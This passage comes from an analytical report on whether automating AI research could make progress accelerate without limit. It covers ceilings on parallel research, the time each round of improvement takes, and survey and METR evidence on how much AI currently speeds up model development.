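| 59 percent | 2/3 | 1 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 26 percent | 1/3 | 1.19 | 3 years | 20 years |
| None | 0 | 1.41 | 9 years | 309 years |

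A becomes infinite after about nine months in the first row and about 18 months in the second. In the other rows it never does. But the first 1,000-fold gain takes 15 months or less in all of Trammell's cases, compared with ten years at the old pace. A ceiling could therefore rule out endless acceleration and still allow a dramatic burst of progress. If the ceiling never rose, however, the burst would fade so quickly that a 1,000-fold gain would take almost as long as at the old pace.

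(These times are too short, because the calculation ignores how long training runs and experiments take.)

The lower r is, the faster the ceiling has to rise to keep progress accelerating. Each doubling of A must raise the ceiling by more than 78 percent if r is 1.2, at the low end of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and by more than 44 percent if r is 1.9, at the high end.

The ceiling matters less when experiments are scarce. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort and the number of experiments is fixed, 10,000 times as much AI labour raises raw effort only 21.5-fold. A ceiling of 16 then reduces the speed-up from 10-fold to 8-fold. Without the shortage of experiments, the same ceiling would reduce it from 1,000-fold to 8-fold. A forecast that already assumes compute will hold back AI research would therefore overstate the slowdown if it also subtracted the ceiling's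 full effect.

Tadepalli's model also has a ceiling on research capacity, but that ceiling comes from the tasks that only people can do. Trammell's ceiling would remain even if AI did every task.

### Why past growth does not reveal the ceiling

The usual estimates of r come from past growth rates, which a ceiling does not affect until research reaches it. Suppose research effort has grown from 1 to 100. That growth would look the same whether the ceiling was 200 or 200 million. But if the ceiling was 200 and didn't rise, another 100-fold increase in researchers would only double effective effort.

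Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually limited progress more than a lack of ways to organise them. This seems plausible, because the number of researchers has grown slowly. According to Chan and colleagues, it took seven decades to grow 100-fold in the United States, or more than ten years per doubling, which gave universities, journals and companies time to adapt. After full automation, an AI workforce could grow 100-fold in months or years, even if efficiency improved no faster than it does now.

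If AI research had already been at its ceiling, the usual estimates of r would be too low. For example, suppose raw effort tripled every year, but effective effort only doubled because companies couldn't use the rest, and A also doubled. Dividing the growth rate of A by that of raw effort would give an r of 0.63, although the return to effective effort was 1. Better coordination would then speed up research more than the estimate implied.

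Broader evidence on returns to scale doesn't help much either. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research*, a preliminary review, found decreasing returns in some settings but generally increasing returns at the level of nations. The increasing returns may not mean that research is far from a ceiling, because research output can be measured in papers, citations or patents. Two teams that publish the same result produce two papers, so these measures can miss the duplication that a ceiling is supposed to represent.

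Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote Forethought's account of the model without a ceiling, have since accepted part of this criticism. As co-authors of Chan and colleagues' paper, they cite Trammell and warn that such models may fail for extremely large amounts of research labour. Economists have tested the models only against growth of a few percent a year. The equations also imply that infinite labour produces infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible when some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed.

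But the paper still uses the model without a ceiling to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. The simulation in which Davidson and colleagues get infinite growth within six years also has no ceiling. Adding one might delay infinite growth or prevent it, depending on how fast the ceiling rises, which nobody has measured.

Chan and colleagues also give an intuitive reason to expect large gains from automation. AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers were ten times slower. This is good evidence that researchers matter now, but weaker evidence about the effect of adding more. In the example of Amdahl's law, cutting a team from 100 people to 10 reduces its speed by 59 percent, whereas expanding it to 1,000 raises it by only 17 percent.

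### What could hold back AI researchers

Trammell shows that no company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, even if each parameter is a single bit. A device that stored all of them with today's technology would be so large that light would take more than 10^(1 trillion) years to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and their choices often depend on earlier results. Some computations within each experiment also have to wait for others, so adding chips allows more experiments at once but doesn't necessarily make any of them faster.

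Researchers also have to coordinate. Suppose every member of a team writes one report a day and needs a minute to read each colleague's report. In a team of 240, everyone spends half of an eight-hour day reading, which leaves the equivalent of 120 people to do research. In a larger team, the extra reading takes up more time than the extra staff add, and a team of 480 would do nothing but read. AI researchers who read 100 times as fast could work in teams of up to 24,000 before adding members reduced the amount of research done, but a company with millions of AI researchers would reach that limit immediately.

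A sensible company would divide its researchers into groups, appoint managers and circulate summaries rather than make everyone read everything. These methods all count as parallelization technology. But someone has to invent and test methods that work for a million AI researchers, and that research has sequential steps of its own.

AI agents may also duplicate each other's research. *Does AI speed up research?* reports that, as of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional labour, but that running an agent twice does not produce two weeks' worth. It compares the agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches and gets no higher on its second visit. In that case, better agents would help more than additional ones.

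A similar problem could affect whole industries. In a theoretical model by Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), AI helps companies combine ideas from distant fields, but relying on it too heavily may make research less original and lead companies to duplicate each other's efforts. The model describes a possible mechanism but doesn't establish how large the effect is.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell says that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be closely correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

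Statistics gives a way to estimate the cost. Suppose n researchers judge how promising an idea is, and the company averages their judgements. If the correlation between any two researchers' errors is q, the average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × q)

fully independent judgements. With a q of 0.05, 100 researchers are worth 16.8 independent ones, and no number of researchers is worth more than 20. These are the same figures as in the example of Amdahl's law, because the two formulas are identical when q equals the share of sequential work. A correlation that would hardly matter in a team of five therefore makes nearly all of a million researchers redundant, at least for this task.

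### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

AI researchers have some advantages over people in working together. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same knowledge and context as existing ones, whereas people need years of education and then time to settle into a job. AI researchers can also share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects replacing human researchers with AI to bring a large, one-time increase in how many can work together productively. AI researchers also presumably won't leave to start rival companies, and some economic models suggest that their staying would help technology advance.

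Copies of an AI are easy to coordinate because they are similar, but their similarity also makes their errors more correlated. A million copies with the same context might all propose the same experiment. Giving them different contexts or training would produce more varied ideas, but the copies would then have to put more effort into keeping each other informed.

Trammell thinks AI teams could eventually be more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. In the averaging example, reducing the correlation from 0.05 to 0.025 would raise the ceiling from 20 to 40 independent researchers. To make a million copies equivalent to 10,000 independent researchers, developers would have to reduce it to about 0.0001. He thinks current models are far less diverse than human teams, so this would take considerable progress.

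Trammell's ceiling limits what a company gains from having more researchers, but not what it gains from having researchers with better judgement. If AI could choose approaches with a 20 percent chance of success instead of 10 percent, a company that tested them one at a time would need, on average, five months instead of ten, and half the money. AI may develop this judgement much faster than people can. In most models of AI improving itself, however, the acceleration comes mainly from growth in the number of researchers.

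For these reasons, Trammell does not conclude that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion in AI capability. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to forecasting one from past growth rates alone. His objection is strongest for forecasts that assume thousands or millions of times today's research effort.

### Measuring the ceiling

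Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The problem could be to make NanoGPT, a small language model with public code, more efficient to train. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the experiment with better coordination software would show how far investment can raise that limit. Long-run growth depends more on how far the limit can be raised than on its current level.

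The experiment would have to separate the effect of working in parallel from that of ideas getting harder to find. A larger group might make less progress per agent because it is badly coordinated or because it has already found the easy improvements. The experiment could keep total effort constant and compare one agent working for 1,000 hours with ten agents working for 100 hours each, and so on. If λ is 0.5 and the improvements are small, each tenfold increase in group size would reduce progress by a factor of about 3.2. Above a ceiling, extra agents would add nothing to make up for the shorter working time, so the factor would rise to ten.

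His paper also proposes studying the history of improvements to NanoGPT. If the improvements work independently, different teams could have found them at the same time. If some are useful only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order. In small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, several improvements to the Transformer together produced a smaller gain than their separate gains would suggest, so on the whole they did not depend on each other to be useful. Teams could perhaps have found them in parallel, though some of their work would have overlapped.

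Results from NanoGPT may not apply to leading models. Experiments on a small model take little compute and its training speed is easy to measure, so many agents can test ideas separately and compare results. Research on leading models depends partly on a few very large runs that every group has to share, so the limit on how much research can be done at once is probably lower.

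## The time each round of improvement takes

A company that could put any number of AI researchers to work at once would still have to finish one model before that model could help build the next. The growth equation dA/dt = k × A^p leaves out this wait. It assumes that every improvement, however small, speeds up research the moment someone finds it. Ord argues that this makes infinite growth look much easier to achieve than it is. He calls the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop the generation time, by analogy with populations, where it is the average age of parents when their children are born. (The symbol τ, or tau, replaces his T, which could be confused with training compute.)

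### Fixed rounds and shrinking rounds

Suppose that each round takes three months and raises algorithmic efficiency, A, tenfold. After a year A has grown 10,000-fold, and after five years 10²⁰-fold. This growth is very fast, but A is finite on any given date because only a finite number of rounds can end by then.

Letting the gains grow from round to round doesn't change this. When p is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the continuous equation makes A infinite after two years. Now suppose that researchers can use their discoveries only at the end of each three-month round, so that progress during a round continues at the speed set at its start. If A starts at 1, the two versions give:

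| Time | Continuous equation | Three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | Infinite | 5.4 |
| 3 years | No value | 575 |
| 4 years | No value | 5 × 10³⁰ |

The rounds delay the explosion by a year or so. After that A outgrows every exponential, yet it never becomes infinite.

A can become infinite in a finite time if the rounds get shorter. Suppose the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about nine hours and the twentieth about 30 seconds, and infinitely many rounds fit into one year. If each round raises A tenfold, A is infinite at the end of that year. Ord credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with a similar example from 1985, in which AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers and therefore their own speed.

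### The theorem

Ord's theorem says exactly when this happens. If round n takes time τₙ, A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- the durations τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + … have a finite sum, and
- the gains in A add up without bound.

If the durations of the rounds have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds end before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting value plus that total. But if the durations have a finite sum and the gains do not, A passes any given level after finitely many rounds, all of which end before the start date plus the sum of the durations.

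An endless series of improvement rounds takes a finite total time only if the rounds shorten fast enough. If they take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the first million rounds take about 14 years, and the total grows without limit as more rounds follow. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, all the rounds together take about 101 years.

Ord uses these two series to show that exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. With the first series, A never becomes infinite, even if every round multiplies it by 2^A. With the second, A becomes infinite even if round n adds only 1/n. Whether a model contains an infinity is also a poor guide to how much will change in the next decade. If A starts at 1, it passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in a little over two years in the first case, but reaches only about 70 after half a century in the second.

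In real companies, rounds overlap because researchers keep improving algorithms while a model trains. Even with this overlap, A can't become infinite in a finite time. Suppose progress is continuous, but its speed at any moment depends on the value of A three months earlier. During the first three months, the speed depends only on values from before the start, which are finite, so A is still finite at the end of that period. The same argument applies to each later three-month period.

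### Which steps more chips can shorten

The theorem does not set a minimum length for a round. In Ord's examples, an AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools, in seconds, while better pretraining takes months and a successor to the lithography machines that print today's best chips could take decades. He expects the fast loops to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones advance too, because each fast loop covers only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. The durations of the fast loops might then have a finite sum, but their gains would not grow without bound. Ord's conclusion depends on this judgement about AI, which he does not prove.

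Pretraining contains two kinds of steps that have to happen in order. Text passes through a network's layers one after another, and after each batch of text the training program adjusts the parameters before the next batch can start. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, turn this into a formula:

minimum duration = 4 × number of layers × delay × D / batch size

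The 4 is there because each layer needs two large multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. The delay is the shortest time in which chips can do one of these multiplications and exchange the results, about 9 millionths of a second. With 100 layers, each adjustment takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second. With batches of 4 million tokens and 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives:

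| Training compute, operations | Training text, trillions of tokens | Adjustments, millions | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 | 4.6 | 5 hours |
| 10²⁸ | 183 | 46 | 2 days |
| 10³⁰ | 1,830 | 456 | 19 days |
| 2 × 10³¹ | 8,200 | 2,040 | 12 weeks |

These minimum times assume unlimited chips, most of them idle. Runs become inefficient well before they get that short, because chips lose time moving data between them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that on ordinary 2024 hardware, this starts to matter when a three-month run exceeds about 10²⁸ operations. That limit on operations rises with the square of the run's duration, so an efficient run of 10²⁶ operations needs about nine days, or about one day with the fastest connections then on sale. Finishing in nine days would take about 430,000 H100s working at 30 percent of peak speed.

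Larger batches would reduce the number of adjustments, but with diminishing returns. In an approximation the paper uses, a batch of what researchers call the critical size achieves half the maximum progress per adjustment, and a batch ten times larger achieves 91 percent. Ten times the chips therefore yield only 1.8 times the progress per adjustment. The critical size grows during training and probably with the size of the run, but researchers disagree about how fast. If it grows quickly, the limits on run size hardly matter in practice.

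Using a model also involves steps in sequence. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues illustrate this with balls bouncing in a box. A formula can give the position of a single ball at any future time, but with five balls each collision depends on earlier ones, so a computer has to work through them in order. They argue that reasoning and decision making are often like the five balls. Their argument rests on an unproven conjecture, accepted by nearly all specialists, that some problems a computer can solve efficiently have no efficient parallel solution. A better method can still provide a shortcut, as when physicists predict the temperature of a gas without following its particles.

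A language model writes tokens one at a time, so more chips let a company run more copies but don't make a long chain of reasoning finish much sooner. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a research task of 500,000 tokens takes 83 minutes. This could make reinforcement learning limit the speed of each round of improvement more than pretraining does. If a developer needed 1,000 updates to the model, and each had to wait for a complete attempt at such a task, this stage would take at least 58 days. Developers can reduce the wait by training on attempts begun by a slightly older version of the model. But reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, as Kaplan describes, and its minimum length grows as the practice tasks get longer.

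### How long rounds take now

Actual training runs last far longer than these minimums, mainly because developers have a limited number of chips and want to train the largest model they can with them. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre could do 23 runs of that size a month, or one every 1.3 days on average. More chips therefore shorten a run of fixed size, but developers have mostly used them for bigger runs. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

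There is an economic reason for this to stop. A run can't fully benefit from chips and methods that appear after it starts, so a developer with a fixed deadline may do better to start later and train for less time. If A and computation per dollar together grow at a steady rate, the best length is

longest worthwhile run = 1 / (growth rate of A + growth rate of computation per dollar)

Epoch AI uses threefold and 1.35-fold growth a year, which are 1.10 and 0.30 in natural logarithms. These rates make the longest worthwhile run 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, and on current trends the longest actual runs would reach that length around May 2027 (90 percent interval August 2025 to September 2029). If the threefold rate were instead tenfold every three months, the longest worthwhile run would last only about 38 days. Faster progress gives developers a reason to shorten their runs, and so shortens each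 round of improvement, but it is doubtful how closely they follow this logic. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* finds that past runs stayed within all but the strictest version of the limit, but that the data don't support the model's account of how developers choose a run's length.

A whole round takes longer than its training run. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) put training at about three months and the gap between a company's frontier models at one to two years. The gap may have shrunk since. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer gw infers a gap of five to six months between two of OpenAI's pretrained models in 2026, and cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. If these figures are right and the steps didn't overlap, the round would still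 have taken about two months even if training had been instant. This is weak evidence of a trend, because it covers only one pair of models and an outsider inferred their dates.

Some of the remaining time goes on experiments and checks before the training run. According to 华尔街见闻's *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that validating a large run beforehand now takes as much compute as training a model did 18 months earlier. More chips can shorten much of this work, except where one test depends on the result of another. After training, a company has to test the model before relying on it, although its own researchers can use it before the public does. Companies could also lengthen this stage on purpose. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross each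 one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Rounds of improvement that require new chips are slower still, because even a perfect chip design takes months to manufacture and install. Buying more of today's chips doesn't shorten that delay.

### Spending efficiency on speed

A developer with fixed chips can shorten its training runs by using better algorithms to train an equally good model with less compute. In a rough research note, Forethought estimates how much the need to retrain would slow an acceleration in software progress. Its central guess is that, once AI does all the research, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole round, the developer must also halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. If one doubling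 were enough without retraining, the developer would need two with it, so retraining slows the fastest accelerations the most.

That calculation assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up. If full automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long, the delay is larger. Forethought's simulations give these times, in months, from full automation until the model reaches infinity:

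| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The simulations still reach infinity because they treat retraining as continuous, with no minimum time. Forethought warns that retraining could slow the acceleration much more if developers can't spread the work over enough chips.

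Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula can be used to estimate when chips would start to lie idle. Forethought's first run uses 10²⁹ operations and takes 100 days, while the formula gives a minimum of six days for a run of that size. If the developer uses every gain in efficiency to shorten runs, the time its chips need is inversely proportional to A. The minimum is inversely proportional only to the square root of A, because the amount of training text shrinks more slowly than the amount of compute. The two times become equal after A has grown about 280-fold, when a run takes roughly nine hours. With the fastest connections of 2024, chips would start to lie idle after a 12-fold gain, when a run takes about eight days.

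Better algorithms could still shorten the run after that, but more slowly. Delays between chips are therefore a weaker obstacle than they first appear. A signal takes about a microsecond to travel between two chips, so no round that involves both can be shorter than that, but such a short minimum would hardly matter. Long practice tasks, testing and manufacturing probably set the minimum that matters, and nobody has measured how far AI could shorten these.

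### What a minimum length rules out

Suppose that rounds halve in length as before, starting at six months, but can't get shorter than a week. A reaches 100,000 times its starting value after 354 days, then grows tenfold every week. It no longer becomes infinite at the end of the first year, but by the end of the second year it would have grown 10⁵⁸-fold. Some limit on A itself would have to stop the growth long before then.

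Ord thinks something like this sequence is plausible, at less absurd scales. Progress starts at the exponential rate of human research, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential when they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. If every round brings the same proportional gain, the growth rate can rise only by the factor by which the rounds shorten, which is 26 in this example. If the gains also increase from round to round, as in the table of three-month rounds, growth keeps accelerating even after the rounds reach their minimum length. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up, without further acceleration, would produce a decade of human-paced progress each year.

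The theorem assumes that each round adds a finite amount to the chosen measure, but some measures can break this assumption. The average time between failures, for example, becomes infinite in a single round of ordinary length if a model stops failing. Ord considers METR's time horizon somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test, but a system could have that and still lack other abilities.

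Past data can't show whether A will become infinite, because both of the theorem's conditions concern the whole endless series of rounds. Growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, A would still be finite on every date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared straight lines with hyperbolic curves, which reach infinity by a finite date, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The results are evidence that progress sped up, mainly because of reasoning models, but they don't show that rounds are getting shorter or could keep getting shorter.

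Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic began publishing three other measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

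## How strong the feedback is at present

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, so researchers can try to measure the feedback as it is now instead of assuming full automation. Cunningham and colleagues propose a test with three numbers. With chips and human labour held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

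Each number is an elasticity, and their product is the strength of the feedback loop. If the product is 0.5, doubling algorithmic efficiency, A, improves AI researchers enough to produce half of another doubling, which leads to a quarter of a doubling, and so on until the effect dies away. If the product is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research, r, at 1, because they assume that A and research effort have both tripled every year.

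The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Across published models, each doubling of training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. A gain in efficiency is assumed to raise the score as much as an equal gain in compute.

The paper has almost no direct evidence of how research effort responds to capability, so it calculates how large the response would have to be to meet the condition. With the other numbers at 1 and 6.5, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

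The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 16 gives 0.087, or about 9 percent per point, so the strength of the loop is 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of about 12-fold over those 16 points. Matching the fourfold gain to Opus 4.8's score is rough, because the staff were rating a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

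The response could also be rising, which an average would not show. If the first eight points had added 3 percent each and the last eight a little over 14 percent each, the total gain would still be fourfold, but the loop would now be just below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response probably is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

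### Changing the inputs

The result depends heavily on how fast A grows, and estimates of its growth range from about twofold to more than tenfold a year. The calculations below use Cunningham and colleagues' formula but are not their findings. If A grows tenfold a year and research effort still triples, r is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. Each point on the index then has to add only about 7 percent, so the observed 9 percent is enough and the conclusion reverses. The strength of the loop becomes 1.18. The reversal occurs when A grows about sevenfold a year.

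But changing only one number isn't quite legitimate. At 6.5 points per logarithmic unit, a gain of 16 points means that effective compute grew about 12-fold. METR was already testing Opus 4.8 in July 2026, so this took less than 17 months. Over 17 months, tenfold annual growth in efficiency would have raised effective compute 26-fold, even without larger training runs. If A did grow that fast, each doubling must have been worth fewer points than the regression implies, and the threshold goes back up to roughly 10 percent. That is too close to the observed 9 percent for the test to be conclusive.

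Correcting for experiments matters more, because the fourfold gain describes what staff get done, while research effort also includes experimental compute. With a weight of one third on labour, four times the labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 2.9 percent per point. The loop's strength falls to 0.19 with threefold growth in A and 0.39 with tenfold growth. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the true response is smaller for this reason, but don't estimate how much smaller.

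### How much AI helps researchers

The fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 people, reported in the system card that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers more detailed questions and got lower estimates. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but hardly matters to the project.

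Even the lower survey answers may be too high. In METR's experiment with software developers in early 2025, participants overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

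A new experiment would provide better evidence, but experiments have become hard to run. When METR tried again in late 2025, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a task took because they did other things while the agent worked. METR (2026) concluded that its estimate was probably a bad proxy for the real effect.

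The table applies the formula to different gains over the same 16 points, before any correction for experiments:

| Source of the figure | Gain | Rise per point | Strength if A grows 3-fold a year | Strength if A grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest median | 1.4-fold | 2 percent | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| METR's survey, highest median | 2-fold | 4 percent | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Anthropic's staff | 4-fold | 9 percent | 0.56 | 1.18 |
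| Gain needed in the original calibration | 12-fold | 15 percent | 1 | 2.1 |

The conclusion therefore reverses only if efficiency grows very fast and Anthropic staff's assessments of themselves are accurate. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and judged that the results provided little information about the level of risk.

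Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa argues from this figure that the gain in research is substantial. If coding took half of a researcher's time and every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work, or much of the new code is worth little. One reply to Kwa leans towards the second explanation, because a team can try more product ideas than before without finding good ones much more often. Kwa says some of his colleagues disagree with him.

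How companies use their chips may be better evidence than what their staff say. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. It would be unlikely to take chips away from experiments unless it expected the agents to be worth more. But the share must have started below 1 percent, since it cannot exceed 100 percent, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public figure for its level.

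The share of a company's research budget spent on inference offers another way to estimate how strongly research effort responds to capability. If the company spends its budget efficiently, the response equals that share multiplied by the value of a better model relative to more copies of the old one. Older data suggest that one point on the index is worth as much as 15 to 30 percent more copies. Reaching the 15 percent threshold would then require spending about half of the research budget on inference if a point is worth 30 percent more copies, and slightly more than the whole budget if it is worth 15 percent. With tenfold growth in A and the other inputs unchanged, a quarter to a half of the budget would be enough. No company has published figures showing whether it spends that much.

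### Faster progress at Anthropic

For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic and tried to measure the pace of progress itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

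The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The factor is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

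METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

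Anthropic's own estimate was similar, though its public wording was more cautious. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in its public August report that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. A private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

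If the pace of progress has doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI's extra help would have been 1.2 times the old one, so that help raised it by a factor of about 1.7. This is far less than a fourfold increase, but close to the 1.6-fold rise in research effort that follows from four times the labour at a weight of one third. The match could be a coincidence, and AI was already giving some help before October 2025. Still, the match suggests that the staff reports and the measured pace conflict less than they seem to.

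A doubled pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic was also adding chips and staff. Burtsev (2026) makes this point in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using a model with an independently derived and closely related threshold of 1. His ratio compares the research productivity that a small gain in capability adds with the productivity lost because the next gain is harder. In his basic model, more staff or chips speed up progress without changing the ratio, so a company can progress very fast with a ratio below 1. It can also pass 1 without anyone noticing, because the effect of a small gain can grow slowly. If the ratio is 1.18 and an improvement takes six months to produce a better model, that effect takes at least two years to double, however much research the company does.

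Burtsev also shows why a calculation for one company may be too pessimistic. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.56 on their own, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's advances. Together they are at 1.06, so improvements would grow as they passed back and forth. But research that keeps getting harder can push the ratio back below 1, which ends the acceleration unless someone finds a new approach.

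### What agents achieve by themselves

METR has also tested agents working without people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and estimated that each further 1 percent improvement takes around 16 hours of work, or $2,500. These figures hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. Taken literally, this puts the harder-ideas exponent, β, near zero over that range, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

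METR then let six models work on a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each run. It measured success by the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same gain. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

Neither GPT-5 nor Opus 4.1 found an improvement that held up when measured again. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. People would have made training about 4 percent faster for $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked some of them, including a faster way of loading data, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The agents' contribution was small compared with all the human work on the contest, which METR values at about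 $250,000.

The horizon estimates are uncertain. If people needed $1,000 for each 1 percent, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. The agents also spent 70 to 90 percent of their money on experiments, many of them probably wasteful. METR expects that a thriftier setup would achieve the same gains for less money, but not much larger gains. The Decoder points out that the test doesn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. It also doesn't measure what people and agents can do together, which is how most AI-assisted research happens.

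The results fit the comparison with an apple-picking robot, which Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty have developed into a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can find improvements worth 1.5 percent in total, and that with each $500 spent it finds 63 percent of those still left. The first $500 brings a gain of 0.95 percent, which people would need almost $2,400 of labour to achieve. The second $500 brings 0.35 percent. After about $1,000, the next dollar brings a larger gain if it is spent on human labour, and $3,750 of human labour would match the full 1.5 percent available from the agent.

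In this model, earlier human work on a problem doesn't reduce an agent's advantage over people, but earlier work by similar agents does. This matters for research on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues treat the efficiency of running models as a separate stock, because more efficient inference lets the same chips run more agents. That creates a second loop, which adds to the first, but the NanoGPT results suggest it is weak at present.

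### Acceleration in only some algorithms or skills

Even a loop that passes the test today could produce only a growth spurt if AI improves just part of model training. When the compute costs of two processes add up, overall efficiency follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

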